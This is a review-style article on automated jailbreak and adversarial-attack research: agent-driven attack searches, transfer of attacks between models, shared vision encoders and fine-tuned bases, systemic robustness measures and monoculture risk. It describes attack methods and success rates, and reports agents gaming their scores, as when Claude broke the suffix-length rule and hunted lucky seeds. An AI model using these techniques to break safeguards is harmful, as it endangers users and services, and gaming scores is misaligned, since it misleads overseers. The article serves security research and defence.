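Most of the progress came from combining parts of published algorithms and adjusting their settings. The best algorithm was one of 46 variants of a single design that differed only in their settings. That design merged two of the agent's earlier versions. New ideas were rare, and most were ways to get a stalled search moving again. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, independently reached the same central idea as Opus. The researchers suspect that this idea is a local optimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve even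 though a very different one might be better.

This involved little invention, but it was enough to beat every published method in the comparison. It also means that each new attack paper gives later loops more material to combine. *Claudini* treats its results as a lower bound on what agents can do, partly because the agent could only test complete attack runs. A human researcher would also examine the details of a failed run and try out half-formed ideas.

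The agents also found ways to improve the score without improving the attack. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a way to start the search from a copy of the target string, which fit in the input. This trick gave a loss of 0.04 on held-out random strings, lower than that of any genuine algorithm in the comparison, but it did worse than the tuned earlier methods on Meta-SecAlign. Testing on new strings had not exposed the trick because it was the same kind of task.

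In another run, Claude stopped finding real improvements and began making the suffix longer than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random seeds. The training loss fell sharply, but the changes did not help on held-out cases.

### Prompts found by automated search

Other loops need only black-box access. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) describes one built by Microsoft's Responsible AI team. A coding agent edits a program that writes jailbreak prompts, and each version has five minutes to attack a set of practice models. The agent keeps a change only if the score rises. Success rate makes up 60% of the score, and the rest rewards varied prompts and success across different models and kinds of harm.

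Three judge models from OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek vote on each answer. The researchers checked them against 1,100 answers people had labelled. With the first scoring instructions, only 66.5% of the answers the judges flagged were really harmful, so about a third of the "successes" guiding the search could have been false. New instructions raised the figure to 91.3%.

Two full runs took about 15 hours and cost $116, more than half of it for the judges. One run used four moderately resistant models for practice, and the other used GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, which are harder to break. The researchers kept 200 successful prompts from each run and sent them unchanged to 11 models from five families. The table shows the percentage that succeeded on the five models that neither run had used for practice. The last column is for JBDistill, the earlier prompt collection that did best on average.

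| Target | Prompts from the moderate run | Prompts from the harder run | JBDistill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 88.0 | 43.5 | 37.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 65.0 | 41.5 | 41.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.0 | 40.5 | 24.6 |
| Grok 4 | 21.0 | 44.5 | 10.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0 | 8.5 | 1.2 |
| Average | 40.0 | 35.7 | 23.0 |

The table measures the transfer of inputs, because Gautam and colleagues sent finished text to the new models. They describe the result as strategies that transfer across five model families, but testing a strategy would mean running the evolved program on new models or having it write new prompts for them.

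Practising on harder models produced prompts that worked more evenly across developers, succeeding 40% to 45% of the time on Phi, Kimi and Grok. But they succeeded only 8.5% of the time on GPT-5.2, even though both practice models also came from OpenAI. The strength of a model's safety training seems to have mattered more here than its developer.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Three of the 11 targets also served as judges, although each had only one vote in three. The researchers compared their prompts with other collections rather than with plain versions of the same requests, so the table cannot show how much the attacks added.

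Another experiment measured how much the agent gained from being able to rewrite the whole program. Over the later cycles against GPT-4.1, the average success rate was 46% when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add prompt templates, and 79% when it could change anything. The best single cycle reached 83% with settings and templates and 85% with full freedom. Full freedom therefore apparently helped mainly by keeping the search from stalling, though the experiment compared the versions on only one model.

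### Transfer in one direction

A search can also work by evolution, without an agent rewriting the program. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, May 2026) used a small language model to write whole conversations as attacks. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 5, and high-scoring attacks became examples for the next round. The search had up to 100 attempts at each of 50 requests from HarmBench.

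The researchers then took the attacks that had succeeded on each of four open models and tried them on the other three. The table gives the percentage that scored at least 4, meaning the model gave a nearly complete harmful answer.

| Attacks found on | Qwen 3 (8B) | gpt-oss (20B) | Llama 3.1 (70B) | gpt-oss (120B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B) | – | 16 | 64 | 2 |
| gpt-oss (20B) | 82 | – | 70 | 24 |
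| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 92 | 8 | – | 6 |
| gpt-oss (120B) | 70 | 72 | 46 | – |

Attacks developed on models that were hard to break usually worked on easier ones, but seldom the other way round. Differences in vulnerability could explain much of this, as with the competition attacks. Qwen 3 answered about a third of the requests without any attack, whereas the larger gpt-oss model answered none.

Model size does not explain the pattern, since attacks transferred far more easily from the 20-billion-parameter model to the 70-billion-parameter one than in the other direction. Model family may explain part of it. Each gpt-oss model was most vulnerable to attacks from the other, which succeeded 72% and 24% of the time, while attacks from Qwen and Llama succeeded against them at most 16% of the time.

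The researchers also took 40 attacks that had scored 5 on the larger gpt-oss model and sent them unchanged to five closed models. The success rate was 90% on GPT-4o mini, 70% on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The result for GPT-5 is far above the 18.67% that Lian and colleagues reported. One reason is that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues sent only attacks that had already earned the top score on the surrogate. Another may be the judge, the larger gpt-oss model. It had also guided the search, so the attacks may have been fitted to its errors, and nobody checked its verdicts by hand. The success threshold matters too, because only 17.5% of the attacks on GPT-5 scored 5.

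Judge errors are less likely to explain the difference between developers. The two Claude models refused outright in 26 and 25 of the 40 cases, while GPT-5 did so in only four. A judge can recognise an outright refusal much more easily than it can grade a partial answer.

### Carrying over the explanation

When an old attack fails on a new model, the model may lack the weakness, or the attack's wording may not suit it. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart with a loop that stores explanations. Each explanation states why an attack works, what condition makes it possible and what evidence would refute it. The agent must commit to an explanation before it designs the attack, and the explanation is accepted only after at least three tests confirm it.

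The targets were three models from Chinese developers, running inside the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. For each held-out case, a language model chose an explanation and used it to write one new attack in a single attempt. These attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best rival search, a rerun of AutoRISE. However, the attacks published with the test sets succeeded about 37% of the time without any search, so the loop's advantage over existing attacks was only about 10 points.

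When used on another model, explanations found on one model had, on average, 88% of the success rate of explanations found on the target itself, but results varied widely between pairs of models. Explanations found on DeepSeek succeeded in 86.7% of cases on MiniMax, compared with 75.6% for those found on MiniMax itself. Explanations found on MiniMax succeeded in only 43.3% of cases on Kimi, compared with 71.1% for those found on Kimi itself.

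The next table compares what each study carried over and what an attacker would have to do on the new model.

| What carried over | Work on the new model | Success on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Finished conversations (Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues) | Send the text | 15% to 90% on five closed models |
| Finished prompts (Gautam and colleagues) | Send the text | 3% to 88% on five unseen models |
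| Explanations (Mao and colleagues) | Write a new attack for each case | On average, 88% of the rate for the model's own explanations |
| An algorithm (*Claudini*) | Obtain the weights and run a new search | 100% of 50 cases |

The success rates are not comparable because the targets, goals and judges all differ. The attacks' requirements are easier to compare. An attacker can send a finished text to any service that accepts text, but needs the target's weights to use the algorithm with the perfect score.

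### Breaking defences in unfamiliar code

The loops described so far ran in test environments that researchers had prepared. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a messier task, breaking published defences for image classifiers. The agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to write a program that altered the images within a fixed limit. A defence counted as broken if the classifier's accuracy fell below half its normal level, so the test needed no judge.

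The benchmark has 51 defences in their original research code and 24 that teachers had rewritten as clear exercises. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the originals (21%) and 13 of the exercises (54%). The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke more of the exercises, 18 of 24, but fewer of the originals. An agent's score on the exercises was therefore a poor predictor of its performance on real code. An attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

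Most failures had little to do with the strength of the defence. The best agent could not get 20 of the 51 originals to run properly, and it could obtain usable gradients for only 22. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the programming library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that this version does not have. Agents are likely to get better at handling old code, so it offers only weak protection. The newest models in the test date from early 2025, so the 21% figure does not show what agents can do now.

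### Does automation favour attackers or defenders?

Developers can use the same loops for red teaming, attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Once AutoRISE has produced its prompts, testing another model costs $1 to $3, so a developer could repeat the test for every release. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) cites Microsoft's experience of testing 100 generative AI products, where automation broadened the testing but human oversight remained indispensable.

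Mao and colleagues used their explanations to design repairs, such as checking for authorisation before an agent takes a privileged action. On one set of tests, the repairs reduced the attacks' average success rate from about 76% to 35%, 14 points lower than with the best general-purpose filter. But these attacks were not designed to get around the repairs. In *AutoDojo* (2026), automated attacks that adapted to the defence regained success against four of five defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks.

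In *CAITLYN*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also automate the repair. When an attack gets past the existing filters, a language model writes a new filter, and a separate program tests it on known attacks and on ordinary inputs before it goes into use. They report that the new filters substantially reduced attack success in three agent environments.

This defensive loop has a harder task than an attacker does, because an attacker needs only one text that works, while a new filter has to stop the attack without blocking ordinary work. The loop also needs an example to learn from, so the first attack of a new kind may succeed. A fair contest would give both sides the same budget and let each respond to the other. Gautam and colleagues suggest this as future work.

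Providers of closed models could refuse to let their agents write attacks, but this would probably not stop a determined attacker. The algorithm that Kimi K2.6 wrote for *Claudini* also reached a 100% success rate on Meta-SecAlign-70B, and anyone can download Kimi.

Access to the target matters more. The developer of a closed model can run gradient-based searches on it in private and fix what they find before release. Outsiders can only run black-box searches or build attacks on surrogate models. With an open-weight model, anyone can run the strongest searches, and the developer cannot fix copies people have already downloaded.

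## Do models with the same base or teacher share weaknesses?

Many developers download an open-weight model and build on it. They may put its image encoder inside a larger system, fine-tune the whole model for one task, or train a different model on its answers. An attacker who knows which model they started from can download it too and use it as a surrogate. How much this helps depends on how many of the original model's weaknesses carry over to the new system.

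### Attacks through a public vision encoder

CLIP models learn to match pictures with captions, and many other vision systems use their image encoders. Hu, Gu and colleagues (*As Firm As Their Foundations*, 2024) built attacks using only these public encoders and tested them on 20 systems that rely on CLIP. They altered each picture so that the encoder's vector for every small patch pointed as far as possible from its original direction, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker does not need to know what the system is for, because the attack only has to corrupt the encoder's output.

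The table shows average results for attacks built on one CLIP encoder. Each task has its own scoring scale, so scores cannot be compared across rows.

| Task | Systems | Score without the attack | Score with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling every pixel (segmentation) | 11 | 48.2 | 12.4 |
| Finding objects of classes seen in training | 6 | 51.5 | 19.0 |
| Finding objects of classes not seen in training | the same 6 | 33.1 | 6.6 |
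| Writing captions | 3 | 95.5 | 47.6 |
| Answering questions about a picture | 2 of the same 3 | 43.0 | 29.2 |

The largest relative drop was for objects of unseen classes, where a system depends most on what CLIP has learned. Question answering was affected least, possibly because models can often guess an answer from the wording of the question. The size of the pixel changes does not explain the damage, because an older attack on the same encoder, with the same limit on those changes, lowered the average segmentation score only to 44.1.

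Hu and colleagues repeated the test with a second CLIP encoder of a different design. For one segmentation system that uses this second design, the score fell from 57.0 to 0.9 when the surrogate had the same design and to 24.8 when it did not. A matching design usually made the attack stronger, but not always. None of the captioning and question-answering systems used either design, so their losses must come from weaknesses that different CLIP encoders share. An attacker may therefore not need the exact encoder inside a product. The type of pretraining also matters, because attacks transferred much less well when they were built on encoders of the same design that had been trained to classify pictures instead of matching them with captions.

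The image jailbreaks of Schaeffer and colleagues failed to transfer even between models with the same encoder, but they had to produce one particular effect on the language model. An attacker who only wants to ruin a caption can do so with almost any damage to the encoder's output.

### What if the developer retrains the encoder?

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, used a similar attack to study 18 public vision models and five kinds of task. They measured how much of the harm of a purpose-built attack a general one can do:

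relative efficiency = 100 × (drop caused by the general attack) ÷ (drop caused by the purpose-built attack).

If a purpose-built attack cuts a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 10%, and the general attack cuts it to 30%, the relative efficiency is 100 × 60/80, or 75%. They report that the general attack worked across tasks, whereas an attack built for one task did the most damage on that task but transferred poorly to others. In their classification and segmentation tests, they trained only a small output network and left the encoder unchanged, so the target contained an exact copy of the surrogate, which is the easiest case for an attacker.

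Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, also studied the harder case. They trained 352 image classifiers from 21 public encoders, or backbones, on four datasets, training only new final layers for some and retraining all the weights for others. They then compared about 20,000 pairs in which the surrogate and the target shared a backbone.

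Attacks crafted on a related classifier worked almost as well as white-box attacks when the developer had trained only the final layers. Full retraining made them much weaker. It helped an attacker most to know whether the developer had retrained the backbone, and next to know the dataset. Knowing the number of new layers hardly helped.

The researchers also tried a simpler attack that used only the backbone and altered a picture to move the backbone's representation of it away from the original representation. This attack did better than almost all of the attacks built on related classifiers, so an attacker who has the backbone may gain little by guessing how the developer trained the rest of the model.

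They also claim, on weak evidence, that this simple attack beats a strong black-box attack. They allowed the black-box attack 10 queries per picture, though by their own account such methods need 1,000 to 100,000. Their success rate counts every wrong label, including those on pictures the target would have misclassified anyway. Every surrogate also shared the target's backbone, so the experiment does not show how much worse a surrogate with an unrelated backbone would have done.

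### Language models fine-tuned from a public base

*One Leak Away* made this comparison for language models. The researchers fine-tuned eight safety-trained open chat models separately on five datasets (two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of mathematics problems), which gave 40 target models. Without an attack, the fine-tuned models still refused nearly all of the 100 harmful test requests. The attacker has white-box access to the base model but cannot query the fine-tuned version.

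The researchers first built GCG attacks on each base and tested them on every base's descendants. Attacks from a model's own base consistently transferred better than attacks from unrelated bases. The table shows average success rates on the five descendants of each base. An attack counts as a success only if it works on both the model it was built on and the target. PGP is the researchers' own method.

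| Base of the target | GCG on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B together | GCG on the target's base | GCG on the target itself | PGP on the target's base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40.2% | 24.4% | 47.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.6% | 9.4% | 29.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.4% | 12.4% | 34.8% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 19.0% | 17.2% | 43.8% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 9.0% | 17.8% | 48.4% | 71.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8% | 30.0% | 59.0% | 86.2% |
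| Gemma 7B | 9.8% | 24.4% | 65.0% | 67.2% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 21.8% | 39.6% | 70.2% | 85.6% |

The first column shows attacks that used Llama 2 7B as one of two surrogates. They succeeded on 40.2% of requests to that model's descendants, but on an average of 9.2% for the other seven groups. They almost never worked on descendants of the larger Llama 2, which has the same developer and family but different weights. This suggests that shared weights matter more than a shared developer, and it fits the experiments of Meade and colleagues, in which triggers did not transfer between the two sizes of Llama 2. However, the larger Llama 2 group was also the hardest to break directly with GCG, so part of the difference may come from its greater resistance.

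Fine-tuning still removed much of GCG's effect. Attacks built on the target's base succeeded 21.9% of the time on average, compared with 49.8% for attacks built on the target itself. For the DeepSeek descendants, attacks built on the pair of unrelated surrogates succeeded slightly more often than those built on the model's own base.

PGP searches for attacks that will survive fine-tuning. The attacker fine-tunes the base on several other tasks and records which attacks still work afterwards. The attacker then trains a simple classifier to recognise those attacks from the base model's activations, and the search favours prompts that the classifier predicts will survive. In each test, the classifier learned from the other four models fine-tuned from the base, not from the target. The success rate averaged 75.9%, higher than for GCG with full access to the target. PGP also uses a different search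 and objective, so this result does not show that access to the base is more useful than access to the target.

PGP's attacks depended less on a shared base. On models fine-tuned with one of the general datasets, attacks built on the target's own base usually did best, but many built on unrelated bases succeeded more than 60% of the time. Attacks built on Qwen 7B worked better on a DeepSeek descendant than on Qwen's own descendant. Attacks built on the larger Llama 2 succeeded about 37% of the time on average against descendants of other models. The success measure may understate how well they transfer, because it counts an attack as successful only if it also works on the model it was built on.

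The researchers varied the fine-tuning to see whether this would remove the weaknesses. Changing the learning rate or the number of passes through the data made little difference. Adding a stage of training on human preferences lowered PGP's average success rate from about 75% to 67% on the models tested. PGP's success rates on two models with 70 billion parameters were 52% to 64%, but the researchers fine-tuned these by freezing the original weights and training small additions, which probably preserves more of the base's weaknesses than full retraining would. The main experiments used only one pass through datasets of 8,000 to 80,000 examples, and a company that retrains a model much more heavily might remove more of the weaknesses.

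### How many attacks would break the whole pool?

A transfer rate does not give the number of attacks that someone would need to break a whole group of models. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, a paper from October 2026, propose a measure of this. The systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) of a pool is

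SAR = k ÷ M,

where M is the number of models in the pool and k is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of them. A model counts as broken if at least one of the attacks works on it.

Suppose there are two pools of four models and the chosen share is 100%. In the first pool, a single attack breaks all four models, so SAR is 1/4, or 0.25. In the second, every attack breaks only one model, so the attacker needs four attacks and SAR is 4/4, or 1.0. Testing the models one at a time would show that every model in both pools can be broken, but not that only the first pool is a monoculture.

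SAR can change with the chosen share of models. If one attack breaks three of the four models and a second breaks the fourth, SAR is 0.5 for the whole pool but 0.25 for three quarters of it, so the researchers calculate it for several shares.

SAR scores are hard to compare across pools of different sizes because the lowest possible value is 1/M, which is 0.25 for four models and 0.125 for eight. SAR is also defined as 1 when no set of attacks can break the chosen share, so a score of 1 can describe either models that fail in different ways or models that hardly fail at all.

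Finding the true minimum is usually impractical, because there are far too many possible attacks. The researchers estimate it by searching for one attack that breaks as many models as possible, setting those models aside, and repeating the search on the rest. The result can be too high for two reasons. The search may miss a broader attack, and choosing the broadest attack at each step does not always give the smallest set. They prove that the estimate is at most

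(1 + ln τ ÷ α) × k,

where τ is the number of models to break and α is the share of the best possible coverage that each search is sure to achieve. To break eight models with a perfect search (α = 1), the limit is about 3.1 times the true minimum. If each search is sure to achieve only half of the best coverage, the limit is about 5.2 times. Nobody can observe α in practice, so the formula explains where the error comes from but does not show how large it is.

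In a test on handwritten digits, the researchers trained three pools of 20 classifiers. The models in the first pool differed only in their random starting weights, those in the second also differed in how they were trained, and those in the third differed in their design as well. As expected, the third pool had the highest SAR, although all three pools had high average accuracies, from 98.0% to 99.2%.

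### What happened after distillation?

The researchers then tested whether models come to share more weaknesses when they learn from the same teacher. They used a pool of six language models (five Qwen models and one Llama) and a more varied pool of eight from five developers. They trained every model on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, and then on text from Claude Opus 4.6, though an appendix gives the version as 4.5. For 100 harmful requests, they built attack suffixes against all the unbroken models at once. The table gives the average number of suffixes needed to break every model in the pool.

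| Pool | Before distillation | After DeepSeek-R1 | After DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Six models | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |

Most of the fall in the eight-model pool came after the models learned from the first teacher, DeepSeek-R1, while most of the fall in the six-model pool came after they learned from the second, Claude Opus. Neither teacher was consistently worse for robustness. The experiment cannot fully separate the two teachers' effects, because every model learned from DeepSeek-R1 first.

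A single resistant model can greatly affect these numbers. Suppose one attack breaks seven of eight models and no attack breaks the eighth. By the paper's definition, the pool then scores 1, as if it needed eight attacks. If distillation makes the eighth model vulnerable to the same attack, the count falls from eight to one, even though the other seven models have not changed.

The average number of attacks needed to break half of each pool is less sensitive to this problem. In the eight-model pool, it fell from about 2.0 to 1.5 after distillation from DeepSeek-R1 and 1.4 after Claude Opus, so the decline was not limited to the most resistant models. In the six-model pool, a single attack could often break half of the models before they shared a teacher. The average there was about 1.2 before distillation, still 1.2 after DeepSeek-R1, and 1.0 at the end.

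### Did the shared teacher cause the fall?

The study compares each pool before and after distillation. It has no control pool whose models learned from different teachers or had the same amount of extra training without a teacher. The fall could therefore come from fine-tuning in general. The distillation experiment by Angell and colleagues had a similar gap.

Extra training can lower the number of attacks needed to break a group of models by making each model easier to break. Suppose each attack has a 50% chance of breaking each of four models, independently of the others. An attacker who tries attacks at random then needs about 3.5 attacks on average to break every model at least once. If the chance rises to 70%, the average falls to about 2.2, although the models are no more alike than before.

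Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation. In a third pool, of ten small language models, the SAR for 85% of the pool fell by 15.0% during training on DeepSeek-R1's text, while the robustness of individual models fell by only 5.3%. SAR also began to fall earlier than individual robustness did.

But the two percentages are hard to compare. If attacks on a model fail 90% of the time, a relative fall of 5.3% lowers the failure rate to about 85.2% and raises the success rate from 10% to 14.8%. If attacks succeed independently, the attacker would then need about a third fewer of them. A small loss of individual robustness can therefore cause a much larger percentage fall in the number of attacks needed, even if the models share no new weakness.

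Changes in refusal and ability could also contribute. If a model gives a harmful answer to the plain request, the study counts it as broken without an attack, so training that erodes refusals would lower the count. The appendix describes the original models in the six-model pool as base models without safety training. Before distillation, some may have failed to answer harmfully because they could not follow the request well. If distillation made them better at answering, the judge would record more harmful answers and the pool would seem less robust.

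The digit classifiers offer a cleaner test because they have no refusals that further training could remove. The researchers further trained the 20 varied classifiers on 240,000 digits labelled by a single teacher. Breaking 85% of the pool then took substantially fewer attacks, though the individual models were not noticeably easier or harder to break. This is the paper's best evidence that a common teacher can give models more weaknesses in common. But the students also all saw the same images, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the images from that of the teacher's labels.

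The estimates for language models also depend on the attack. A stronger search might break a pool with fewer attacks, and it might help more before distillation than after, which would shrink the difference. The researchers found the same trend when they repeated parts of the experiment with another source of starting suffixes, with a version of GCG, and with a method that rewrites the whole request in ordinary language. This makes it less likely that the fall is specific to one search method. The evidence from the rewriting method is weaker, because the comparison used separately selected sets of 25 requests for the original models and 22 for the distilled ones.

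## When do shared weaknesses become a systemic risk?

Many models can share a weakness without endangering anyone but their own users. European law uses "systemic risk" for dangers that spread further, but defines the term differently for finance and for AI. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which set up the European Systemic Risk Board to oversee the financial system, defines it as a risk of disruption in that system that could seriously harm the wider economy.

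*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk to cover only risks specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market because of the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", for example from a model to the products companies build on it.

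The financial definition is based on the failure of a system, whatever the cause, while the AI Act's is based on what a model can do. Suppose thousands of products rely on the same small, old image encoder, and one kind of altered picture fools them all. If that did enough damage, the risk would be systemic in the financial sense, but probably not under the AI Act, because the encoder is far less capable than the most advanced models. The risk from an advanced model that helped people make biological weapons could meet the AI Act's definition even if no other model had the same weakness. The financial definition fits shared weaknesses better because the danger comes from many services failing together.

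### Ten services and one attack

Suppose a given attack has a 10% chance of breaking each of ten services. The services may fail independently, or they may share a weakness completely, so that the attack breaks all of them or none.

| | Independent failures | Fully shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of services broken | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one breaks | 65% | 10% |
| Chance that all ten break | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 |

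The attack success rate is the same in both columns, so a test that measures only this rate cannot distinguish the two cases. Even a little sharing greatly raises the chance that all ten services fail together. If the attack has a 1% chance of breaking a component that all ten use, and otherwise breaks the services independently, the chance of total failure is about 1%, which is 100 million times the chance with no sharing.

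A shared weakness raises the expected harm only if services failing together do more damage than the same number failing separately. Suppose each of ten services has a 10% chance of failing. Each failure does 1 unit of harm while customers can switch to another service, but the failure of all ten does 100 because customers have nowhere to go. The expected harm is then about 1 unit if the failures are independent and 10 if they come from a shared weakness.

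The one-in-ten-billion figure also assumes that the attacker tries only one attack. An attacker can try many, save the ones that work, and use them all on the same day. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of working against each service, the attacker needs about 28 attempts on average to find an attack for every service, compared with 10 if the services share every weakness. Diversity nearly triples the number of attempts needed, but does not make breaking every service practically impossible. This is why Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues count the attacks needed to break a whole pool of models.

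### From computer worms to foundation models

The monoculture argument in computing is older than language models. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that nearly all personal computers ran Microsoft's operating systems and so had the same vulnerabilities. Worms such as Slammer and Nimda, which copy themselves between computers, could spread quickly because their targets were so similar. Spare computers protect against random faults, but not against an attack that can also reach the spares. The researchers proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or critical industry. The trade association that published their report had long campaigned against Microsoft's dominance, though it says the researchers reached their conclusions independently.

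In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even if nobody attacks it. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, one after the other in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own private algorithm or with a more accurate public one. Under certain conditions, each firm does better with the public algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet the two hires would be better on average if both firms used their private ones. Two independent rankings contain more information than one ranking used twice, and this can outweigh the public algorithm's greater accuracy.

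*Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, examined what happens when many decision-makers build on the same components, including foundation models. Systems that share components may be more likely to make the same decisions, so someone wrongly rejected by one may be rejected everywhere.

A worm's author looks for a flaw and exploits it, but a shared hiring algorithm can waste information or treat the same people badly without any attacker. Evidence that models make the same ordinary mistakes is therefore directly relevant to the hiring arguments but only indirectly relevant to attacks.

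### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer. They used data from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions and the other with 71 models answering 14,042. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 60% and 33%.

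Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even if they had different developers and designs. The questions could explain part of this. If an answer key contains a mistake, for example, good models will tend to give the same correct answer, and the leaderboard will count it as a shared error.

In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues had each firm rank applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interview the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. The figure would be about 0.3% if the firms' choices were independent, and 75% if all of them used the same model for the same job. Using different models therefore left far fewer applicants without interviews, but still many more than independent choices would have. Some of the agreement may be justified, because several models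 can correctly rank an unsuitable applicant low.

None of this shows that one attack would break many models. Agreement among shared errors does not measure how often two models are wrong together. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong and choose the same answer in 60% of their shared errors. If they fail on exactly the same questions, they give the same wrong answer to 6% of all questions. If both fail on only 1% of questions, the figure is 0.6%.

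Attackers also choose their inputs, while a benchmark uses a fixed set of ordinary questions. Two models can do equally well on ordinary inputs and still need different attacks, like the linear and quadratic digit classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues constructed. But networks that rarely make mistakes on ordinary images often fail on the same altered ones.

Whether a jailbreak works also depends on safety training and filters, which a multiple-choice test doesn't measure. Two highly capable models might make similar factual errors while one refuses an attack that succeeds on the other. Angell and colleagues found a loose link between similarity and transfer, which suggests that ordinary similarity is relevant, but researchers can't convert a 60% agreement rate into a transfer rate without measuring shared errors and shared attacks on the same models.

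### Trading agents that read the same news

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied how similar behaviour can affect a whole market. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and split each trade into a response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and a residual, such as a reaction to a recent price trend.

If the residuals of N traders are independent, they mostly cancel out as N grows. If they have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

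(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²,

where σ² is the variance of one trader's residual. Adding traders shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, so even an unlimited number of such traders would remove only about half of the variance.

Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated residuals, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. This suggests that buying models from different companies might not help much. However, seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent observations would be.

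The researchers then ran simulated markets for a single asset. Each market mixed traders that placed random orders with agents that all used the same language model. As agents replaced random traders, the price followed the asset's true value more closely. The similarity between agents did no harm here because the agents had accurate information and mostly traded in the right direction.

In another version, every agent received eight comments per round claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower one. With only language-model agents in the market, the average pricing error was then five to seven times as large as with only random traders. The share of the agents' orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% under neutral commentary to between 42% and 68% under the false commentary, depending on the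 model.

This is closer to an attack than the leaderboard results are, because one set of misleading texts worked on three models from two companies. It is unclear whether the models had a special weakness, because a human trader who saw eight warnings about an estimate, and nothing to contradict them, might distrust it too. The random traders ignored all information, so they could not be misled, and the study had no comparison group of people who read the comments. The agents in each market all used the same model, so these simulations do not test whether a mixture of models would have been safer. Ross and colleagues caution that real markets have many assets, changing liquidity and traders who adapt.

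Others have warned of similar dangers without measuring them. A report from the ESRB's scientific advisers (ESRB, 2025) discusses how AI might create systemic risk in finance. According to Lexpert's *Rising AI use may impact financial stability*, Canada's securities regulators say heavy reliance on a few AI models could harm liquidity and affect volatility. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) use "monoculture collapse" for agents built on similar models that are vulnerable to the same inputs. They apply it to agents within a single organisation, where one bad document could mislead both an agent and the agent checking its work.

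### What transfer, universality and automation each add

Transfer lets an attacker develop attacks on a public model and then use them against a closed one. The attacker can make thousands of failed attempts on a downloaded model without the closed model's provider seeing any of them. Even a low transfer rate may be enough for one attack to succeed. If an attacker prepares 40 attacks and each has an independent 5% chance of working on the target, the chance that at least one works is 87%. The chance would be lower if the attacks were similar and tended to fail together.

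Breaking one closed model causes wide harm only if many services use that model or the attack also works on other companies' models. Some attacks in the agent competition worked on several companies' models, but real services differ from one another more than the test set-ups did.

An attacker can reuse a universal trigger, which lowers the average cost per use. Suppose a trigger costs $1,000 to find and one cent to send. Each use costs about $100 if the attacker uses it ten times, but only two cents if the attacker uses it 100,000 times. An attacker who needed a separate search for every request would pay the search cost each time.

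How far a universal trigger spreads depends on who has to act. A jailbreak works only for people who choose to send it, so its harm grows with the number of malicious users. In a prompt injection, one attacker can plant text on a popular web page and reach the many agents that read it, without needing access to the agents themselves. But the injection works only on agents that are able to carry out its instructions.

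Automation may shorten the useful life of a patch. Suppose a provider takes R days to find and block each new attack, and the attacker then takes S days to find another. The fraction of time during which a working attack exists is R ÷ (R + S). If R is 7 and S is 63, this fraction is 10%. If automated search cuts S to 3, the fraction rises to 70%. If the provider also automates its repairs and cuts R to 1, the fraction falls to 25%.

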